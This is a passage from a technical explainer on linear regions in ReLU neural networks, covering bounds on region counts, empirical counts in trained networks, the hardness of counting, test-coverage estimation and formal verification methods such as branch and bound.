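regions, provided that every layer is at least as wide as the input. According to Huchette and colleagues, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam improved this in 2018 by adding 1 to each rounded factor, for networks whose layers all have at least 3n₀ neurons.

The simplest upper bound is 2ᴺ for N neurons, because there are no more patterns than that. A much better one multiplies the one-layer sums together, on the assumption that each layer cuts every existing region as often as its hyperplanes allow. For two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, the bounds are as follows:

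| Bound on the maximum | Regions |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, Montúfar and colleagues | 16² · 16² · 529 ≈ 35 million |
| Lower bound, 2018 improvement | 17² · 17² · 529 ≈ 44 million |
| Upper bound, product of one-layer sums | 529³ ≈ 148 million |
| Upper bound, all patterns | 2⁹⁶ ≈ 8 · 10²⁸ |

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam also lowered the upper bound for networks with narrow layers. If only k neurons of a layer are on in some region, the layer's output varies in at most k dimensions there, which limits how many pieces later layers can divide that region into. In a network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons, the first layer makes four regions. Where both of its neurons are on, the second layer can make four pieces. In each of the two regions where one neuron is on, the second layer receives values along a line and can make only three. Where both are off, it receives a constant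 and cannot divide the region. The total is 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11, whereas the product of one-layer sums is 16.

The general formula adds up the products

C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L for which each j_l lies between 0 and the smallest of n₀, n_l and the differences n₁ − j₁, …, n_{l−1} − j_{l−1}. In the example, j₁ is the number of first-layer neurons that are off. The same formula shows that depth doesn't always raise the maximum. For four neurons it gives:

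| Inputs | One layer of four (exact maximum) | Two layers of two (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 11 |
| 4 or more | 16 | 11 |

The deeper network can have more regions when there is one input, but it always has fewer when there are three or more. With one input, two layers of the tent map divide the whole line into six pieces. Serra and Ramalingam (2018) mention this reversal in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* and add that the known upper and lower bounds coincide only for networks with a single input.

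### Why random weights give far fewer regions

The maximum number of regions is of little use for testing if real networks don't come near it. Montúfar and colleagues argue that high counts aren't limited to isolated choices of weights. Every region they count has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights eliminates none of them, and random weights have a positive probability of producing at least as many. They concede that this probability may be very small.

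In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) took Telgarsky's sawtooth network, which makes 2ⁿ teeth with only 3n + 4 neurons, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases. Most of the pieces disappeared. The tent map shows how this can happen. If noise lowers a layer's peak from 1 to 0.4, the second neuron of the next layer, which switches on at 0.5, stays off for every input and adds no pieces.

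The general argument is easiest to follow along a line. A region ends wherever some neuron's weighted sum crosses the threshold set by its bias. If the threshold is random and its probability density never exceeds C, the expected number of crossings is at most C times the total amount the sum rises and falls along the line. When the sum's slope is moderate, that amount is moderate too, whichever layer the neuron is in. Each neuron then adds a roughly constant number of boundaries per unit of length, so the total number of boundaries grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The tent network can exceed this limit because its slopes double with every layer. As x goes from 0 to 1, the value that enters the tenth layer rises and falls by a total of 512.

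Hanin and Rolnick extend the argument to any number of inputs in their paper on activation patterns. Their theorem applies to a ReLU network with one output and no shared weights, under these assumptions:

- The weights are random and have a probability density. So do the biases, even when all the weights and the other biases are fixed.
- There is a constant C_grad such that, for every neuron, every input and every m ≥ 1, the average of the m-th power of the gradient's length is at most C_grad to the power m. The gradient here is that of the sum entering the neuron.
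- There is a constant C_bias such that the joint density of any k biases, given everything else, is at most C_bias to the power k.

Let the network have N neurons and n inputs, with N at least n. For every sufficiently large cube in the input space, the average number of regions that meet the cube is then at most

volume of the cube · (TN)ⁿ / n!,

where T depends only on the two constants. Depth doesn't appear in the formula, although it can affect C_grad. In wide networks with standard random weights, C_grad stays bounded. Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees this during training. If the constants grow, the theorem still holds, but the bound becomes weaker.

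They expect the whole input space to contain an average of at most about Nⁿ/n! regions, which is the same as the one-layer count. They support this with a heuristic argument and experiments, but don't prove it.

### Counts in trained networks

The experiments are from 2019 and use small networks, most of them trained on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in planes through the origin and two random training images. Before training, the planes contained about N²/2 regions, as the formula predicts for two dimensions. The number fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and never grew exponentially over 20 passes through the data.

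Classifying digits is an easy task, so a harder one might have produced more regions. To test this, they replaced some of the labels with random ones, which forces a network to memorise individual images. Each network had 96 neurons, in three layers of 32. They counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image, where the predicted number was also 96. The counts stayed close to this throughout training, and networks that had to memorise more images had only slightly more regions.

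They also trained networks of this shape to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. These networks started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training raised the number to only a small multiple of that at every learning rate they tried. A network of this shape can have at least 44 million regions, and more regions would have helped with the task, but training didn't find weights that produce that many. This is the best evidence in the paper that ordinary training produces far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum.

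Hanin and Rolnick's other 2019 paper reports similar counts along lines, with roughly one region per neuron before training and a small multiple of that afterwards, in networks with test accuracies of 95% to 98%. The distance from a random input to the nearest region boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. Larger networks therefore tend to have narrower regions around a given input, even though the count along a line grows only in proportion to N.

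Later studies show that the training method and the task also affect the number of regions. Huchette and colleagues report that Zhang and Wu (2020) found more regions in networks trained with batch normalisation or dropout. They also cite Cohan and colleagues (2022), who counted the region changes between consecutive states of an agent controlled by a network. Training increased that number by 50%. This increase fits the claim that counts stay within a small factor of their starting value, although a path through visited states is a different kind of sample from a straight line.

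### What "surprisingly few" is worth

The title of Hanin and Rolnick's paper describes activation patterns as "surprisingly few". The implications for a tester depend mainly on the number of inputs, as the one-layer sum shows for two sizes of network.

With 5 inputs and 300 neurons, a reasonable size for a small controller, the sum is C(300, 0) + … + C(300, 5) ≈ 2 · 10¹⁰. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 · 10⁹⁰, conceivable patterns, so only a tiny fraction of them can occur. Checking every region would take a lot of computation but would be possible. At one millisecond per region, one computer would need about 230 days, and a thousand working in parallel would need less than six hours.

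With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and 1,024 neurons, the sum runs from C(1024, 0) to C(1024, 784). The largest binomial coefficients are near C(1024, 512), well within this range, so the sum leaves out less than one pattern in 10⁶⁰. It is practically equal to 2¹⁰²⁴, the total number of patterns, which is about 10³⁰⁸. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on the number of regions for a network that takes images as input. The approximation Nⁿ/n! is even less informative here, because it exceeds 10⁴²⁹.

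The counts on MNIST are much lower because they cover only lines and planes. A line through the 784-dimensional input space of this larger network would cross roughly 1,000 regions and a plane about 500,000, while the whole space could contain 10³⁰⁸. A tester can therefore examine every region on the line between two images, but not every region around them in all directions. The count for the whole space also includes regions of inputs that look like random noise and may never arise in use, so it doesn't show how many regions real data occupy.

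### Why exact counting is hard

These estimates describe networks on average. To find the number for one particular network, a tester has to count its regions. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no method can do this for every network in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

Counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to a puzzle when a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

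Counting regions can be hard even though the formula for one layer is easy to evaluate, because the formula is exact only for hyperplanes in general position. The hard cases are those in which many hyperplanes meet. For example, the hyperplanes of the neurons max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₃) and max(0, x₁ − x₃) all contain the line x₁ = x₂ = x₃. Each region corresponds to one ordering of the three inputs by size, so there are six regions, but the formula gives eight. The six orderings also match the six ways to put arrows on the sides of a triangle without making a loop. Counting these loop-free arrangements on larger graphs is a known #P-hard problem, and a fast method for counting regions would solve it. The formula is exact for weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, because they avoid these coincidences.

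Even deciding whether a network has more than one region can be hard when it has two or more hidden layers. Under the four definitions that depend only on the function, a network has more than one region exactly when its function is not affine everywhere. Stargalla and colleagues show that deciding this is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula consists of clauses that must all be true, and the problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to its n variables achieves this. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let the network compute

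max(0, 1/(n + 1) − D(x) − U(x)).

D(x) is the sum of each coordinate's distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. U(x) is a penalty that equals the number of failed clauses when every coordinate is 0 or 1. The first hidden layer can compute both, and the second takes the outer maximum. D and U are both zero at an assignment that satisfies the formula, so the network outputs 1/(n + 1) there. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere, because a failed clause contributes a penalty of at least 1/(n + 1) near an assignment, and D is at least that large farther away.

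For the formula "not a, and (a or b)", the penalty is max(0, a) + max(0, 1 − a − b). The assignment a = 0, b = 1 satisfies both clauses, so the network outputs 1/3 at (0, 1). At (1, 1) the first clause fails, so the penalty is 1 and the output is zero. This network has more than one region because the formula has a solution. A program that could always determine whether a network has one region or several could therefore determine whether a formula has a solution.

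Using the same idea, Stargalla and colleagues build a network with three hidden layers that has exactly one region if the formula has no solution and at least 2ⁿ + 1 if it does. Any method guaranteed to come within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 of the true count could tell the two cases apart, so finding such an approximation is NP-hard too. For two hidden layers, they prove the same result with a somewhat smaller factor.

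These results for deeper networks don't extend to activation regions. A network has more than one activation region whenever a first-layer neuron has a nonzero input weight, which is easy to check. It is not known whether activation regions are also hard to count approximately. All the hardness results describe the worst case, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks may have few enough regions to allow faster algorithms.

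### Programs that list or estimate regions

The most direct way to count activation regions is to go through all 2ᴺ strings of digits and use linear programs to check which ones occur. Stargalla and colleagues point out that this method needs little memory, since it only has to keep a running total. However, it takes far too long even for 300 neurons, because almost all the strings belong to no region.

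Practical programs visit only patterns that occur. Several, including those by Xu and colleagues, Vincent and Schwager, and Gaines and Bi, start in one region and move to its neighbours. They solve linear programs to find which of the region's inequalities form its sides. Crossing a side normally switches one neuron and leads to a neighbouring region. The program repeats these steps in each new region until it finds no new patterns. Both the work and the list of visited patterns grow with the number of regions. For the network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons, storing 2 · 10¹⁰ patterns at one bit per neuron would take about 750 gigabytes.

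Counting the regions in a slice of the input space takes much less computation than counting them in the whole space. Hanin and Rolnick start with a line or a polygon and add the neurons one at a time, from the first layer to the last. Within each existing region a neuron's sum is affine, so they only have to check its sign at the corners. If the signs differ, the neuron's boundary runs through the region and splits it. They used this method to map the regions in planes through the input space of an MNIST network with 192 neurons. The method also works in three or more dimensions, but slows down as the number of regions rises.

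Another approach counts regions with a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable that is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off, and every valid combination of these values is a region. Huchette and colleagues consider this impractical for large networks, because solvers generally find the combinations one by one.

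Serra and Ramalingam use the same formulation to estimate the number of regions without listing them all. Their program picks a random group of neurons and keeps only the patterns in which an even number of those neurons are on, or only those in which an odd number are. Each condition removes about half of the remaining patterns. If some patterns regularly remain after r conditions, there were probably at least about 2ʳ to begin with. Removing all of the tent network's 1,024 regions would take around ten conditions. The method gives a lower bound that holds with a stated probability. In their tests, it was considerably faster than exact counting and gave results of a similar order of magnitude.

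They also suggest reporting the base-2 logarithm of the count, which is the smallest number of neurons that could produce that many patterns. The tent network has 20 neurons and scores 10. The 300-neuron network, with an estimated 2 · 10¹⁰ regions, scores about 34.

The estimate that takes the least computation needs no solver. Huchette and colleagues describe how Xiong and colleagues (2020) ran a network on sampled inputs and counted the distinct activation patterns. This takes one run per input and gives only a lower bound, because it misses every region that the sample doesn't reach.

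## Finding out whether new inputs fall in regions already tested

A tester can't tell from the total number of regions what share of future inputs will fall in regions already tested. One network may have 10³⁰⁸ regions, with most of its inputs in practice falling in a few hundred of them. Another may have a million regions, with inputs spread evenly over them. Tests on 10,000 inputs could cover most future inputs to the first network but at most 1% of those to the second.

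A region is occupied if it contains at least one tested input. The useful number is the probability that a future input falls in an occupied region, which we can call the coverage of the tests. Lee and colleagues similarly count only the regions that data points occupy, because they argue that a count over the whole input space misses the structure of the data.

### Estimating coverage from the tests themselves

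The tester runs the network on n inputs, records the activation pattern for each one, and counts how many inputs have each pattern. The patterns take up little memory. For 10,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, they need 1.25 megabytes.

The number of distinct patterns is the number of occupied regions. The number of patterns that occur exactly once, N₁, is more informative, because the chance that the next input falls in an unoccupied region is approximately

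N₁ / n.

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Coverage is then about 1 − N₁/n.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose ten inputs have the patterns A, A, A, A, B, B, B, C, C and D. If we set aside each input in turn and look for its pattern among the other nine, only the input with pattern D has no match, so one input in ten would have been new. An input has no match exactly when its pattern occurs once, so the share of inputs without a match is always N₁/n.

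Each check uses n − 1 tested inputs rather than n. If region r has probability p_r, the average value of N₁/n over many samples is the sum of p_r(1 − p_r)ⁿ⁻¹ over all regions. After n inputs, the average chance that a new input falls in an unoccupied region is the sum of p_r(1 − p_r)ⁿ. The two sums differ by less than 1/n, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 inputs.

If 10,000 inputs all have different patterns, N₁ is 10,000 and the estimate is 1, so practically every new input will fall in an untested region. If 2,000 of the patterns occur once, the estimate is 0.2 and coverage is about 80%, whether the other 8,000 inputs share four patterns or 4,000. The estimate can't be calculated from the number of distinct patterns alone. With 5,000 patterns among 10,000 inputs, every pattern might occur twice, which gives an estimate of 0, or 4,999 might occur once and the last one 5,001 times, which gives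 an estimate of about 0.5.

An estimate of 1 doesn't prove coverage is exactly zero. To get an upper bound on coverage, the tester can treat half of the inputs as tested and the other half as new. If none of 5,000 new inputs matches a tested pattern, coverage is below 0.06% with 95% confidence.

More tests may not help much. Suppose each input is equally likely to fall in any of k regions. The chance that n inputs all fall in different regions is about exp(−n²/2k). For 10,000 inputs, this chance reaches 5% only if k is at least about 17 million. Even with 17 million regions, the tester would need about 12 million inputs to cover half of them.

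The estimate is also valid only if the tested inputs are independent draws from the same source as the future inputs. Consecutive frames of a video are not independent. Each frame may share a pattern with the one before it, which pushes the estimate towards zero even though a new video would fall in other regions. Training inputs are also unsuitable, because training has adjusted the region boundaries in response to them. No estimate of this kind covers an attacker who deliberately looks for untested regions.

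Even when coverage is high, the tester still has to run a linear program in each occupied region to check that the network behaves well there. The tester can start with the regions that contain the most inputs, then use a fresh sample to estimate what share of future inputs the finished proofs cover.

### How often inputs share a region

None of the studies discussed here reports how often a held-out input has exactly the same pattern as a training input. Lee and colleagues came closest in 2019, when they trained a four-layer network on 55,000 MNIST digits and counted the regions that the 10,000 test images occupied. They compared test images with each other, which is what the Good–Turing estimate requires.

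They count connected sets with a single gradient. They bound this number below by the number of different matrices A among the images and above by the number of different activation patterns. The two bounds were equal, so the counts are also counts of activation patterns, and no two of these patterns had the same matrix A, as expected from Hanin and Rolnick's theorem.

| Training | Test accuracy | Occupied regions | Good–Turing estimate | Median distance to nearest boundary |
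|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| With a weaker penalty for nearby boundaries | 98% | 9,986 | 0.997 to 0.999 | 0.0092 |
| With a stronger penalty | 97% | 8,523 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.0297 |

The estimates follow from the counts. If 10,000 images occupy 8,523 regions, at least 7,046 of those regions must contain exactly one image. If fewer did, there would be more than 10,000 images, because every other occupied region contains at least two. At most 8,522 regions can contain exactly one image, with the remaining 1,478 images all in one region.

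With ordinary training, each of the 10,000 test images fell in a different linear region. A proof for all of those regions would therefore apply to almost no new digits, even though recognizing digits is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. With the stronger penalty, the proof would apply to between 15% and 30% of new digits.

These regions are small. Lee and colleagues also measured how far any single pixel can change before the image leaves its region. The median was 0.0053 with ordinary training and 0.159 with the stronger penalty. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one of the 255 steps of grey is about 0.0039. With ordinary training, a typical image would then stay in its region if any one pixel changed by one step, but would leave it if the most sensitive pixel changed by two. With the stronger penalty, it would stay in its region if any one pixel changed by up to 40 steps.

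The credit network with 160 hidden neurons had almost as many occupied regions as training cases, which puts the estimate at about 0.88 or higher. This is only a rough guide because it comes from training cases. In the clothing network, nearly every new coat or pullover would probably fall in the one dominant region, where a single affine function makes many mistakes. A network with no hidden neurons always has full coverage after one test. Coverage is valuable only if the network is also accurate enough for its task.

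### Whether boundaries crowd around the data

Regions near real inputs could be larger or smaller than those elsewhere. To find out, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, developed an upper bound on the number of regions that a ball around an input can overlap. Moving the input by at most r changes a first-layer neuron's sum by at most r times the length of its weight vector. If that is too little to change the sum's sign, the neuron cannot switch anywhere in the ball. For later layers, the method adds up the largest possible changes in the previous layer, multiplied by the sizes of the weights. If C neurons might still switch, the ball overlaps at most 2^C regions.

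In the two-neuron network used earlier for proofs, the input (1, 0.2) gives sums of 0.8 and 0.2, and both weight vectors have length √2. Moving the input by up to 0.3 can therefore change each sum by at most about 0.42. This could switch the second neuron but not the first, so the ball of radius 0.3 around the input meets at most two regions.

Zhu and colleagues applied this to networks with two or three hidden layers that distinguished the digits 0 and 4. They shrank the images to 6 × 6 pixels and used balls of radius 0.4 around 1,000 training images, 1,000 test images and two sets of 1,000 random images. Over 20 passes through the data, the limits fell and then rose for all four sets, while the average distance to the nearest boundary rose and then fell. The pattern was clearer around real images than around random ones, and it resembles the early dip and recovery that Hanin and Rolnick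 found in the number of regions.

Zhu and colleagues also report that balls around training images tend to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points. If this holds generally, the average region size across the input space would overstate the size of the regions that real inputs occupy. But the evidence is weak because they compare upper limits on the number of regions. These limits are exact only when no neuron can switch, and they could be looser for one kind of image than another.

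Two other lines of work study how networks behave near data rather than across the whole input space. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, credit Novak and colleagues (2018) with showing that networks are strongly robust near their training data, especially with ReLUs and with altered copies of the training images. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, report that Patel and Montúfar (2025) measure the density of affine regions over the distribution of inputs and link it to how a network learns. This density is closer to what a tester needs than a total count, because it gives more weight to places where inputs are common, but it still doesn't show how often two inputs share a region.

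### How the training task affects region size

Muthivhi and van Zyl compared networks trained with labels to self-supervised networks, which are trained without labels. A self-supervised network learns to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, such as a cropped copy and a blurred one. Contrastive methods, including SimCLR and MoCo, also push the outputs for different images apart, but SimSiam does not.

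The comparison used MNIST digits and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Muthivhi and van Zyl mapped the regions on a plane through three images from different classes after 100 passes through the data:

| Training method | MNIST accuracy | Regions, MNIST | FashionMNIST accuracy | Regions, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with labels | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| SimCLR | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
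| MoCo | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |

MNIST regions had an average area of 0.12 for the classifier, 0.34 for SimCLR and 0.40 for SimSiam. Their shape hardly varied across methods. Regions averaged about 3.5 sides, and their average elongation corresponds to a bounding box whose short side is 0.6 to 0.7 times its long side.

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy, but the classifier's final accuracy is more than four percentage points above SimCLR's on both tasks. A fairer comparison in the same paper is with a contrastive network trained with labels. When that network's MNIST accuracy was 83.7%, it had about 7,200 regions, and SimCLR had 40% fewer at nearly equal accuracy. All of these networks are weak for MNIST, where Lee and colleagues' ordinary network reached 98%. The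 plane contains only three of the images, so larger regions on it make it more plausible that real images share regions, but don't show that they do.

Large regions can also be a sign of failure. Self-supervised training sometimes collapses, where the network gives nearly the same output for every image. Muthivhi and van Zyl caused this collapse by removing a part of SimSiam that normally prevents it. After about 150 training steps, about 5% of the original regions were left. The spread of the outputs, which is the usual warning sign, began to fall only around step 400.

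Qi and colleagues found a similar failure in June 2026 by giving networks more to memorise. They scattered random points over a square, gave them random labels, and trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They counted the regions in the square exactly and found about 1,151 before training. The table gives the average counts after 10,000 passes through the data and the highest Good–Turing estimate each count allows.

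| Points to memorise | Regions in the square | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,950 | 1 |
| 500 | 3,929 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1,502 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 452 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 0.007 |

The last column follows because patterns that occur once cannot outnumber the regions. With 10,000 points and 68 regions, coverage must be at least 99.3%. A tester who looked only at coverage would prefer this network to all the others, even though it had failed to form a useful boundary between the two classes.

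Qi and colleagues describe this as reduced use of regions under increasing task complexity. They measure complexity by the number of randomly labelled points, so the result may not extend to tasks that are harder in other ways. In Muthivhi and van Zyl's experiments, the classifier had six times as many regions on clothing, the harder task, as on digits, but the clothing network also had more than twice as many parameters. The number of regions also depended on the optimiser. With 5,000 points, training with plain stochastic gradient descent left 962 regions, compared with 452 for Adam. The number fell less with three inputs than with two. After 100 passes, networks of the same shape went from about 12,700 regions to 12,209 with 10,000 points and to 6,163 with 100,000.

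### Training for larger regions

An engineer who wants inputs to share regions more often can train the network to keep boundaries away from the data. As before, an input's distance to a neuron's boundary is |z|/|g|, where z is the neuron's sum and g is its gradient. Lee and colleagues first tried to maximise the smallest such distance directly, but that objective is hard to optimise because it depends on one neuron at a time and changes abruptly. Their final method adds a penalty for each neuron and averages it over the network:

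|g|² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|).

The first term keeps the gradient short. The second pushes the sum at least 1 away from zero, and the constant C sets how strongly. Both terms are necessary because multiplying a first-layer neuron's weights and bias by 10 makes both |z| and |g| ten times larger, which leaves the boundary where it was.

On MNIST, the penalty made the median distance about 15 times larger without lowering the rounded accuracy of 98%. Making it about 50 times larger instead lowered accuracy to 97%, which raises the number of errors from roughly 200 to 300 in 10,000 images. At 98% accuracy, test images in the same region always had the same label, but at 97% some regions contained different digits that look alike, such as 1 and 7. If the network classifies those digits differently, a proof that it predicts one label can cover only part of the region.

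Training with an approximate version of the penalty, which estimates the gradients from a few pixels, took a little over twice as long per step as ordinary training. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to a recurrent network that identifies speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. The median distance rose about threefold with accuracy unchanged at 98%, and about twentyfold with accuracy at 97%. They chose the settings using the test data, so these accuracies are somewhat overestimated.

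Results for larger images are much less encouraging. For photographs with about 270,000 input values, computing the distances required too much computation, so Lee and colleagues instead measured how much the gradient changed when they altered each pixel by up to 8/256. The penalty reduced the median of the average change by only 6%, and accuracy was almost the same (80.8% with the penalty and 80.7% without). A slightly steadier gradient is useful for explanations, but it is no reason to expect two photographs to share a region.

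### Removing boundaries from a trained network

In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of regions after training. They aim to speed up planning programs that contain a network, where the solver has to search through the network's activation patterns.

The method looks for neurons that are almost always off or almost always on. For example, a neuron that outputs max(0, x − 0.95) for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 is on for only 5% of them. Lowering its bias by 0.05 turns it off everywhere, so the engineer can delete it, and the boundary at 0.95 disappears. This changes the neuron's output by 0.00125 on average and by 0.05 at most. The method compensates for the average change by adjusting the biases of the next layer. It treats neurons that are almost always on in a similar way, and it merges neurons whose outputs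 rise and fall together.

In one example with random weights, these steps reduced a network from 107 regions to 44, and its outputs still accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the original outputs. In a larger problem, planning aviation fuel production with three networks, the same steps cut computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference.

Testers have to treat the reduced network as a new one, because its outputs differ slightly from the original's and proofs for the original don't apply to it. The compensation also corrects only the average error on a sample of inputs. The output could change much more than average on a rare input where a deleted neuron used to matter, and safety tests may be meant to check exactly such inputs.

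### Adding boundaries near the data

By contrast, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, penalise large pre-activation sums so that more neurons switch close to the training data. They reason that a network with more affine pieces near the data can fit it more flexibly. They prove that k boundaries crossing a small neighbourhood in a regular way divide it into at least k + 1 regions. The penalty is strongest early in training and fades later.

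With 500 random points in a square, the penalty increased the exact number of regions in both types of network Wei and colleagues tried, and test accuracy was higher for most of the training. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, four networks trained with the penalty learned faster at first and finished with equal or slightly higher accuracy. Wei and colleagues did not count regions there, so the gain may have another cause. One of the four networks was a transformer with smooth activation functions, which their theory doesn't cover. The penalty also depends only on |z|, which a network can reduce by shrinking its weights without moving any boundary.

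Region seeding and Lee and colleagues' penalty push the sums in opposite directions, yet neither reduced accuracy much in these experiments. It therefore seems possible to move the boundaries considerably without losing much accuracy. An engineer who plans to rely on shared regions can use this to enlarge them, whereas region seeding would probably lower coverage.

According to Plate and colleagues, Zhang and Wu found that ordinary training settings affect both the size and number of regions. Coverage is therefore worth measuring again after any change to the training procedure.

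### Regions that share only a label

Some papers use "region" to mean something other than a linear region. In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) count connected sets of inputs that receive the same predicted label. They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and counted these sets along lines between training images. Networks with fewer sets had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 within each type. Larger learning rates and smaller batches led to fewer sets.

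These results don't show how many activation regions a network has. One activation region can contain two labels, as the region with pattern 11 in the two-neuron network does. Many activation regions can also share one label. If the tent network from the previous section labels every output of at least zero "accept", all 1,024 activation regions in the interval from 0 to 1 have that label.

Li and colleagues draw the same distinction. Two inputs in one of their regions have the same label and are connected by a path along which the label never changes. The path may bend, so inputs on the straight line between them can have other labels, and the network may compute the two outputs with entirely different neurons. A low count of these regions is evidence that a classifier has simple decision boundaries, but a tester can't use it to extend a proof from one input to another.

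## Proving a property for many regions at once

A network that takes images as input may have 10³⁰⁸ regions, and a new image usually falls in one that no tested image occupies. Proving a property one region at a time would therefore cover very few of the inputs the network processes in use. A program called a verifier can instead prove a property for a set of inputs that spans an enormous number of regions, without having to list the regions. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves the property for every input in the set or finds an input that violates it.

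### Bounds that hold across regions

The verifier first calculates a lower and an upper limit for the sum that enters each neuron, valid for every input in the set. A neuron is on throughout the set if its lower limit is positive, and off throughout if its upper limit is zero or less. The remaining neurons are undecided, because they may be on for some inputs and off for others. If 12 of a network's 1,024 neurons are undecided, at most 2¹² = 4,096 patterns can occur in the set.

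The two-neuron network used earlier shows how a verifier can handle several patterns together. Its margin is m = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Let x₁ range from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.4. This set includes inputs with the patterns 11, 10 and 00. The first neuron's sum lies between −0.4 and 1, and the second's between −1 and 0.4, so both neurons are undecided.

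The simplest bound uses only these limits. Since h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 0.4, m is at least 0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, which is too low to prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but h₂ reaches 0.4 only at (1, 0.4), where h₁ is 0.6.

A better method replaces each maximum with a straight line and keeps the inputs in the formula. For sums between −1 and 0.4, the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the line that joins its two ends, so h₂ is at most (2/7)(x₁ + x₂). The graph also never falls below a line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1, so h₁ is at least (4/7)(x₁ − x₂). Together these give

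m ≥ (4/7)(x₁ − x₂) − (4/7)(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5 = 0.5 − (8/7)x₂.

When x₂ is at most 0.4, the margin is at least 0.04, so the desired output wins in all three regions. This proves the property without examining each region separately.

The slope of 4/7 was chosen deliberately, because slopes of 0 and 1 give bounds of −0.3 and −0.13, which are both too low to prove the property. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such slopes automatically to make the bound as high as it can, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

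### Splitting on undecided neurons

If x₂ can go up to 0.45, the best bound of this kind is −0.06, although the true minimum is 0.15. The verifier then picks an undecided neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases.

Suppose it picks neuron 2. If neuron 2 is off, h₂ is zero and the margin is at least 0.5. If neuron 2 is on, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. Since x₂ is at most 0.45, x₁ must be at least 0.55, so x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.1 and neuron 1 is also on. The margin is then −x₁ − 3x₂ + 2.5, which is at least 0.15. Two undecided neurons could have required four cases, but two were enough because fixing neuron 2 as on also decided neuron 1.

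This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound for each case, closes the case if the bound is good enough to prove the property, and otherwise splits it again. If it has to split on every undecided neuron, each remaining case is a single activation region, where a linear program gives the exact answer. With 12 undecided neurons, the worst case is 4,096 linear programs, but the bounds often settle most of the patterns in groups. This isn't guaranteed, because the verification problem is NP-hard.

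A verifier can also split the set of inputs, for example by halving the range of one coordinate. PyRAT, another leading verifier, splits the inputs for small problems and splits on neurons for larger ReLU networks. Many verifiers also search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. They start from an input in the set and repeatedly move it in the direction that lowers the margin. If x₂ can go up to 0.6 in the example, this search could find (1, 0.6), where the margin is −0.3.

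The difficulty depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that some decided neurons become undecided, without changing the function. Its developers use it to make test problems harder for verifiers.

### Collision avoidance, from days to minutes

Much of the early work on verification used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation and five possible turn advisories. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. Ladner and colleagues report that the original run times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs didn't finish.

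The competition now uses 186 combinations of a property and a network from this system, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

By the earlier estimate, checking every region of a network this size one at a time could take about 230 days. The verifiers take less than two minutes because they rule out large groups of patterns together, although faster hardware also helps.

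### What verifiers can handle now

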